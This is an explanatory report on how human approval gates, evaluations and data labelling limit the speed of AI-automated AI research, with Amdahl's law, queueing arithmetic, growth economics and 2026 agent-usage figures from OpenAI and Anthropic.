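# Human approvals, evaluations and data labels as limits on the speed of automated AI research

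## How AI research is done and where people still decide, check and label

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, developing new training methods, improving hardware and building new tools for models to use, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University. Much of the leading work happens inside a few companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies increasingly hand the work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI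 aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can do a human researcher's whole job, by March 2028.

OpenAI writes that its staff still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At other stages, people grade answers, compare replies so that a model can learn what users like, and take part in studies. Each of these steps takes time, and agents can't always start the next task while they wait.

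### From an idea to a released model

The most detailed public map of the work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its name from a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. It divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' output by the same scheme, and glosses the phases roughly like this:

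- **Decide:** which projects to start, which to continue, and where resources go.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and testing models, looking after the hardware, and keeping finished models available to users.
- **Analyse:** making sense of experiments, models, deployments and other people's research.
- **Communicate:** passing on findings, feedback, status and decisions.

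An improvement usually goes through these phases several times, and each round takes more resources than the last. Suppose a researcher thinks a chatbot would be more useful if it asked a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, instead of guessing.

Someone has to decide whether an idea is worth a few days and some computing power. Toner and colleagues assign that choice to research scientists, who also form hypotheses and interpret odd results, while research engineers mostly write the code, find bugs and keep experiments running. The scientist then designs the change and decides what result would count as success. Agents can help with both, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's research agents produced in August 2026. That is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes few words whether a person or an agent makes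 it.

Building goes faster because an agent can write most of the code. A person reads as much of it as the stakes seem to require. The project also needs data, in this case a set of ambiguous requests, which people used to write by hand. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

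The next step is a small training run, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output fits the data or scores better on some measure. Someone has to watch the run for crashes and strange behaviour, and agents increasingly do this. When the run finishes, someone has to work out whether the model now asks better questions or only more of them. If the gain looks real, the team will want to repeat the experiment on a larger model, because some gains in small models disappear in large ones. That needs more chips, which other teams also want, so the project returns to the decide phase, where a person with a budget decides whether to go ahead.

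If the larger experiment also works, the change becomes a candidate for the main training run, which produces the company's next model. People decide which changes go into that run, where many teams' improvements have to work together. OpenAI says capabilities advance when all the steps go right at once, and warns that a failure anywhere can hold back the entire loop.

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Another program can often compute the score for a maths problem or a piece of code. For qualities that no program can compute, such as whether a user welcomed a clarifying question, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer when they compare two. A model can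 also make these comparisons. Toner and colleagues report that companies now use AI judges at massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and assist safety training, work that would previously have required human judgement.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which concerns whether models act as their developers intend, lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, a kind of stress test. Human experts write hard questions and grade the answers that no program can grade, and volunteers or professionals sometimes take the same test to provide a baseline for the model's score.

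The company then decides whether to go ahead through a safety review, the tests and sign-offs it requires before it trains a model further, lets its staff use it or releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for three stages: containment for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). If that becomes the rule, reviewers may examine a model several times before it is finished, rather than mostly near the end as they did before.

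After approval, staff use the model and report problems, the model is released to the public, and the public's reactions inform the next round of decisions. Throughout this process, people communicate through memos, meetings and status reports. Some of this communication may become unnecessary. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can share information in other ways.

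Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt, and adds that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research at all, in which case a list of current human work wouldn't show how that progress happens. The list also covers only the research itself. A company also has to raise money, hire people and buy or rent computers, and those activities have their own delays.

### Gates, waiting times and the step that sets the pace

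A **human gate** is a step that a person must finish before the next step of research can start. Similarly, an electrical inspector has to approve a house's wiring before the builders close up the wall. Writing a blog post about a finished experiment is not a human gate, because nobody has to wait for it.

The **latency** of such a step is the time one item takes to pass through it, however many people work there. Its **throughput** is the number of items it can handle in a given time, which more workers can raise. A hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from a patient's sample may need two days to get a result. With more technicians and incubators, it can process ten times as many samples, but each patient still waits two days.

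Queues make throughput and latency easy to confuse. If a building inspector needs one hour per house but is booked for three weeks, the owner sees a three-week delay. A second inspector would cut the wait, so the shortage is one of throughput. The time plaster takes to dry is latency, because hiring more people doesn't shorten it. In AI research, a backlog of agent-written code that nobody has read is mostly a throughput problem. A study of how people's habits change over a month of using a chatbot has a latency of at least a month.

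The **binding** step is the one that, if shortened, would speed up the whole process most. If the windows for the house take four months to arrive and nobody can finish the walls without them, a quicker inspector saves the owner little time. So a human gate can be slow, irritating and expensive without being binding. The binding step may not involve a person. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on its research, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The binding step can also change as automation advances. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

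Epoch AI's rating scale is useful here. It scores each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Counted in hours of labour, the difference between 4 and 5 is small. For the calendar it could be the biggest difference on the scale, because at 4 finished work still waits until somebody looks at it, and that somebody may be asleep. (Epoch AI admits that its present scores are quite subjective, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.)

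### Why a person is there at all

Human gates look alike on a project plan, but people stand at them for different reasons, and better AI affects each reason differently.

People are often still needed because they have an ability that the AI lacks. Limits of this kind weaken as models improve, and some have already gone. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected the near-term change to come in coding. Agents have since taken on much of that coding, though their success varies even within engineering. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents succeed without human help, which are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.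 In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

An ability gate also tends to remain for some time after AI becomes able to do the work. Before a company replaces human graders with an AI, it needs some reason to trust the AI's grades, and the obvious way to get one is to compare them with human grades. People then check a sample instead of grading everything, and it may take a while before no human checking is needed.

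Other steps need people because people are what is being measured. For example, a developer may want to know whether users like being asked clarifying questions. A more capable model can predict what users would say, and a good enough prediction may let the developer ask fewer people or ask them less often. But the developer still has to check the predictions against real users from time to time, because tastes change as people get used to a product. AI can also design a better study and analyse the results in minutes, but a study of a month's use still takes a month. Developers who shorten a step like this therefore usually do so by measuring less, which makes them more likely to be wrong about people.

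The remaining reason is *authority*, which means that someone has the right to decide and will have to answer for the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An AI that gave better advice than the advisory group would not gain the power to approve anything as a result. The people who hold that power would have to give it up, or someone above them would have to take it away.

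Better AI can weaken gates of authority, but it can also add more of them. Toner and colleagues expect faster research and strong competition between companies to leave less time for human review and to produce fewer outputs that a person can follow. A manager who approves forty pages of agent-written analysis in five minutes is still formally reviewing it, but the review adds little delay and little value. More capable models can also trigger more review. OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. An AI that is better at research may well be better at dangerous tasks too. In that case, the same progress that removes gates of ability would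 add gates of authority earlier in the research cycle.

Most steps need a person for more than one reason. Whoever allocates computing power needs good judgement about research, which is an ability, and also the authority to refuse a team's request. People who compare two chatbot replies may be supplying their taste, if asked which reply is friendlier, or their competence, if asked which proof is correct. One way to separate the reasons is to imagine an AI as competent as any expert doing the step alone, and ask what would be missing. Nothing would be missing when it checked the proofs. The friendliness comparison would lack the users' own opinions, and the release decision would lack someone entitled to make it.

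The distinction matters for a dispute that the Georgetown workshop could not settle. Some participants expected AI to take over a growing share of research and speed it up so much that any remaining bottlenecks would soon fall. Others expected progress to go only as fast as people could do the tasks left to them, or expected new human tasks to keep appearing as the old ones went. The optimistic argument is about what AI will be able to do. It applies to a month-long study of users only if developers can do without the study, and to a board's approval only if the board will hand over its vote or cast it very quickly.

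Toner and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in advance, since a bottleneck that nobody has seen may not exist or may not have started to slow research yet. But the human steps already take measurable amounts of time. Once research labour is abundant, those steps may determine how fast AI progresses, or developers may shorten them, bypass them, or find that the wait was for chips all along.

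## When a slow human step limits the whole: the arithmetic and the economics

Making a team's agents ten times as fast speeds up its projects by less than ten times, because part of every project is spent waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that one cycle of AI research, from an idea to a decision about the result, takes ten weeks: six for labour, such as writing code and interpreting results, three for training runs and tests on the chips, and one for human gates. If agents make the labour ten times faster, it takes 0.6 weeks and the whole cycle takes 4.6, which is 2.2 times as fast. The human gates still take a week, but their share of the cycle rises from 10% to 22%.

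The general rule is **Amdahl's law**, which comes from computer science. To derive it, call the original time 1. Let *p* be the share of that time that an improvement affects, and *s* the factor by which it speeds that share up. The affected part now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). In the example *p* is 0.6, so even unlimited labour makes the cycle only 2.5 times as fast. If the computing time also fell to zero, the human week would remain and limit the speed-up to tenfold.

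| | Labour (weeks) | Computing (weeks) | Human gates (weeks) | Whole cycle (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Labour ten times faster | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited labour | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited labour, no computing time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Computing is still the binding step in the 4.6-week cycle, even though approvals have doubled their share of the calendar. Halving the computing time would save a week and a half, while halving the week spent on human gates would save half a week. Those gates become binding only once computing takes less than a week.

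The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. A company with many projects can move its agents to another project while the first one waits for approval, so a week's wait delays one project but leaves no agents idle. That doesn't help when each cycle needs the result of the one before, as in recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve the next AI systems and those do the same faster. A new model can't start improving its successor until somebody has finished training it and cleared it for use.

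### Faster agents and the reviewer's queue

The arithmetic so far assumes that the human steps take one week however fast the agents become. In practice, faster agents send more work to the same people, and the delay can grow much faster than the workload.

Take a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day on average, with items arriving at random and some taking longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, a new item waits for everything already there and then for its own review. If there are *L* items on average and the reviewer handles *m* a day, the average stay is *W* = (*L* + 1)/*m* days. The number of items present also equals the number arriving each day, *a*, times how long each one stays, so *L* = *aW*. (If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays a quarter of an hour, the shop contains five customers on average.) Putting the two together gives

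*W* = 1 / (*m* − *a*)

When 5 items arrive each day, each spends 0.2 days waiting and being reviewed. At 9 a day, each takes a full day, and at 9.9, each takes ten days. The review itself always takes a tenth of an eight-hour day, or 48 minutes. Between 9 and 9.9 items a day, the reviewer's work rises by 10% but the delay rises tenfold, because a reviewer with almost no slack can't catch up after a busy spell. At more than 10 items a day, the backlog keeps growing.

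A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the ten days to about an hour. Even with a hundred reviewers, each item would still take 48 minutes to review, because hiring shortens the wait in the queue but not the review itself.

The queue makes the earlier sum look a little optimistic. Suppose several teams with ten-week cycles together send the reviewer 4.5 items a day. The reviewer is idle more than half the time and each item takes 0.18 days, so nobody would call this a bottleneck. Then agents shorten the cycles to 4.6 weeks. The same teams now send 9.8 items a day, and the formula gives a delay of more than four days. (The delay would slow the teams down and thin out their submissions, so the real figure would settle somewhat lower.)

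### Weak links and the cost of checking

Economists who study growth have a similar idea, the weak link. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, use it to ask what AI will do to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the outputs of many tasks, *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on, into a total:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. If every task but one had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the remaining task. When σ is exactly one half, the formula reduces to 1/*Y* = Σ 1/*Yᵢ*. Since 1/*Yᵢ* is the time that task *i* takes per unit, the total time per unit is the sum of the task times, and Amdahl's law follows. When σ is between one half and one, a slow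 step matters less than under Amdahl's law.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones adds that people now have on their desks roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

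In the historical half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth came mostly from giving machines more tasks. By analogy, further improvements in coding agents would do little to speed up a research cycle once coding takes almost no time, and the next large gain would have to come from a task that people still do.

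Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth in an economy where automation also speeds up the production of ideas. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. They describe these numbers as preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms automated in which year, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. According to the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and co-authors built a model with bottlenecks in which growth can still explode, provided that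 automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls human checking "the ultimate weak link". The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people need time to read the work, judge it and see how things turn out. Agents can then do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check. The paper cites early commercial use of AI as a sign of this, since the first popular products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

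Some argue that even if AI automated 99% of the work, the 1% of essential human oversight would still hold back a growth explosion. Under Amdahl's law, that 1% limits the speedup to a hundredfold. This rules out infinite growth, but it is a weak limit, since ten years of research could still happen in about five weeks.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it and companies are giving the junior work to agents. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That figure only measures employment, and any shortage of senior reviewers would take years to appear. Meanwhile, experts are writing down what they know as training data, which helps AI replace them. Catalini and colleagues count this as a loss of human expertise, but it could speed up research, because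 a step that depends on an expert's ability no longer has to wait for the expert once a model has that ability.

When checking is expensive, people can skip it instead of waiting. Catalini and colleagues think competition will make it profitable to deploy unchecked work, because the company keeps the gains while others bear much of the harm. If they are right, scarce verification may lead to fast research with hidden mistakes rather than slow research.

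How much checking needs a person also varies by field. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does almost all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people, and concludes that the harder limits become choosing what to pursue, physical evidence, validation, trust and accountable authority. It makes an exception for mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where the whole process can run inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, as having removed a critical bottleneck for new algorithms. In AI research, a program can establish whether new code runs faster or a model scores higher on a maths test, but it can't yet establish whether a line of research deserves a tenth of the company's chips.

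### Ways around a slow step

Amdahl's law starts from a fixed list of steps, and a company can change the list.

The simplest change is to start the training run while the reviewer is still reading the plan, so that the human week fits inside the three weeks of computing. With labour ten times faster, the cycle then takes 3.6 weeks instead of 4.6, and the speed-up rises from 2.2 to 2.8. The company will sometimes have to throw away a run because the reviewer says no. This only works for steps that the company can undo, so a public release still has to wait for approval.

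Approving requests in batches saves time because the reviewer has to learn a project's background only once. Suppose ten requests each take 30 minutes to review, including 20 minutes on background they all share. Reviewing them separately takes five hours, while reviewing them together takes two. But the first request has to wait for the tenth to arrive, so batching raises throughput but can make latency worse. A budget avoids this wait because the manager approves a month of computing time in advance, and the agents use it without asking again.

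A reviewer can also check only a sample. Someone who reads 10 items a day can cover 100 by reading one in ten. But if two of each day's 100 items contain a serious mistake, the reviewer catches about one mistake every five days, and the others go through. Sampling is good enough for estimating how often the agents go wrong, but it offers poor protection against a single disastrous mistake. It therefore suits grading training data much better than approving a dangerous experiment.

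Finally, a manager can delegate the decision to a more junior person or to another AI system. Catalini and colleagues raise a serious objection to using another AI, which is that it may share the first one's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one item out of ten and an AI checker misses one mistake out of ten. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake, one item in a hundred is approved with a mistake in it. If the checker learned from the same data and has the same blind spots as the agent, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A company can reduce this risk by using a different kind of check, such as running the code, and by having people look at some of the items the AI approved.

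These replies have a close parallel in the debate about computing power, where the objection is that AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so past some point extra AI researchers add nothing. Tom Davidson answers this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He uses the economists' formula with two inputs, AI labour and computing power, and writes ρ for (σ − 1)/σ. With equal weights on the inputs and a fixed stock of chips, unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is twofold at ρ = −1, about sixfold at −0.4 (which corresponds to one estimate for American manufacturing), 32-fold at −0.2 and 1,024-fold at −0.1. The maximum speed-up therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured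 well for AI research.

Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas an influx of AI researchers would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the input assumed to be fixed grows. Long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones, and Davidson uses Jones's own explanation that firms, given time, invent ways of producing that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI systems might need only days for a reorganisation that takes human firms years. There are also several routes to better AI, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Davidson concludes that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop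 an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. He puts the chance that AI developers will achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%.

Much of this also applies to human gates that rest on ability. Agents can prepare clearer evidence so that a reviewer decides in ten minutes instead of an hour, just as a better algorithm gets more from a chip. Developers can also favour research that a program can score. If human gates have a weight of 10%, the same formula gives a ceiling of tenfold when ρ is −1 and about 316-fold when it is −0.4. Nobody has estimated ρ for human review either, so the tenfold limit in the ten-week example depends on the assumption that the human week can't change.

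The analogy fails for steps that require someone's authority. A researcher wants computing power for its results and will accept the same results from a cheaper source. An approval counts because of who gives it, so going around a company's board breaks the rule instead of saving time. But a board can vote in a minute if it wants to, while a training run has to finish its calculations. The delay in getting approval depends on how much care the approvers choose to take, how often they meet, and any rules that bind them. More AI labour doesn't change those things by itself, though competition might.

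### What researchers expected and where scientists now wait

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three.

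Amdahl's law lets us estimate from these answers how much of present research time extra labour can't shorten. That share would be about half if 900 times the labour gave only a twofold speed-up, and about 5% if it gave a twentyfold speed-up. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of tasks waiting for chips.

The interviewees could not name human approvals as a limit, because the scenario had already replaced everyone in the company. The interviews are therefore evidence about computing power once human approvals are gone. A few remarks come closer to the question of approvals. One researcher thought executives can hold up information in today's companies, and that fixing this might bring substantial gains, but also guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that go ahead regardless. Another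 warned that the AI copies might slow each other down, "all having to review each other's pull requests" (proposed changes to the code). Because there were only five interviewees, recruited through the interviewers' own networks, the range of their answers is more useful than any average. Epoch AI's interviews of the same year were mainly about which tasks AI would take over and when, so they don't settle how long people would delay the remaining work.

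At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that participants talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The pictures differ mainly in what happens to *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up. Participants who expected an explosion thought that *p* would keep climbing. The limit on the overall speedup is 2.5-fold when *p* is 60%, tenfold at 90%, a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%, so each remaining human task matters more than the last. In the picture that Toner and colleagues name after Amdahl, *p* stops climbing because AI writes code and runs experiments but doesn't devise whole research programmes or operate data centres. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of human contribution, even if it is very rapid. In a "fizzle", AI does more and more of the research, but the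 results are too small to keep the acceleration going, and removing human gates wouldn't change that.

People who expected fast AI progress and people who expected an early plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame a lack of good software tools. When AI took over more tasks, those expecting a plateau could reply that the tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade. That reply is stronger for the steps in AI research that need a human than it is for coding, because many of those steps are not easy to describe or grade.

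A survey of scientists outside AI companies gives some evidence of where work piles up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours.

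The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Codreanu acknowledges to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. If many are poor, little is lost when more of them go untested. Codreanu suspects that most are worth considering and hopes AI can help rank them, but expects people to keep validating results in the short and medium term. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found something similar in the messages of 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise.

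A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that faster work at the start need not mean more finished research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how the company gave 400 social scientists access to its coding agent. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical studies than a comparison group but finished no more papers, whether submitted to journals or posted online. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the extra studies may still lead to publications.

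## Researchers steering and checking agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both give their researchers large numbers of agents, and both published figures on the results in 2026. OpenAI's figures show how often a person still has to step in. Anthropic's mostly measure the amount of code, but the company also let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, use internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

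### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's. The median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly in January. By mid-August, the median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers.

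These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach still adds six hours to the total. OpenAI also uses "researcher" loosely to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI had an AI system classify agents' sessions by outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. But someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The analysis leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the ones that people would also find hardest to check.

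The September figures include the number of interventions but not how long each one held up the work, which depends a lot on whether someone is available to help. If an agent gets stuck at 11 p.m. and its user comes back at 9 a.m., a two-minute correction comes ten hours late. A stuck agent matters less when a researcher runs several at once, as a growing number at OpenAI do, because the others can carry on. But the researcher is also interrupted more often. If each agent needs help once every five hours, someone running four of them has to help one every 75 minutes on average.

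OpenAI's November figures use a stricter standard, counting only tasks that agents finish without help. OpenAI estimates that in October agents did this for 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% refers to delegated tasks, so it depends on what researchers choose to delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, but overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at. The first seems more likely, since OpenAI had already noticed its researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

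The average also obscures the gap in OpenAI's figures between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is useful to automate because runs can crash overnight, when people don't want to be watching them. But at 79%, about one in five monitoring tasks still needs a person or goes wrong.

### What a 46% success rate saves

A 46% success rate saves less human time than it might seem to, because someone has to check every result to find the good ones. Suppose that 100 tasks would each take a person three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and that the person redoes every failure from scratch.

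| Agents' success rate | Checking (hours) | Redoing failures (hours) | Total human time (hours) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents used | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 23% | 33 | 231 | 264 | 1.1 |
| 46% | 33 | 162 | 195 | 1.5 |
| 79% | 33 | 63 | 96 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 33 | 0 | 33 | 9 |

Doubling the agents' success rate from 23% to 46% cuts the person's work by only about a quarter. Checking makes up 13% of that work at a 23% success rate and 17% at 46%, and it would be all of the work if the agents never failed.

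The table probably understates how useful the agents are, since a failed attempt often leaves something usable and a short correction can fix it. But it could overstate their usefulness in one respect, because 20 minutes of checking may not be enough to find a subtle mistake in three hours' work.

Researchers at OpenAI now need less technical help from colleagues. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI says attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Agents can now explain error messages well enough that researchers don't have to wait for a colleague to do it. Little seems to be lost, though the support teams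 may hear less about what keeps breaking.

Agents produced noticeably more technical help and monitoring between January and August, while planning remained a minimal share of their output. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of coding agents grew alongside that rise, but OpenAI's stock of chips had also grown a lot, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents alone. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than measures like these.

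### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but does not yet have a system that could design its own successor without people. The best-known figure is that Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

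In an analysis on METR's website, Kwa (2026) asks what this implies about research. Kwa divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes that each took half the time before AI. Suppose every unit of research needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instant, researchers could at most double the other work, by giving it all their time, and would then need only twice as much code.

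Amdahl's law gives the same twofold ceiling when *p* is one half, but Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code. Kwa concludes that the other work can't be a strict limit if the new code is as useful as the old and researchers divide their time sensibly.

Kwa then estimates how much more research people get done, using the economists' formula and the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, extra code helps little without more of the other work. For each value of σ, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code.

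| σ | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column barely changes. If code is of little use on its own, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free most of their time for other work. If code can replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. Kwa finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time on it, and therefore rules out values of σ below about 0.5.

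The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since agents write longer code than people do. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as a rough central figure, Kwa reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for agents helping less with high-stakes code, Kwa estimates researchers' output at 1.84 to 2.08 times the old level.

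People also have agents write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Some researchers may also enjoy coding with agents more than the rest of their job. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and considers 2.5x a reasonable central estimate, but acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

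For the strict limit to hold, six of every eight lines would have to add nothing to research. After Kwa's correction for longer code, a little over half of the remaining code would have to be useless. That's a lot of waste, but not an absurd amount when code takes almost no effort to produce.

The argument also applies less to human checking than to human work in general. Kwa seems to treat code review as part of coding, so the model doesn't include it separately. Kwa also says that very fast coding could leave researchers with no time to read the code, which would let the code grow even longer. If that has happened, part of the eightfold rise comes from people checking less before they merge.

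In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic describes the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and puts the effect of AI on the company's overall progress at well short of a doubling. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, which is for researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa converts researchers' output into research speed with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which speed is labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If researchers get 2.83 times as much done with the same computing power, research goes 1.77 times as fast.

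### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

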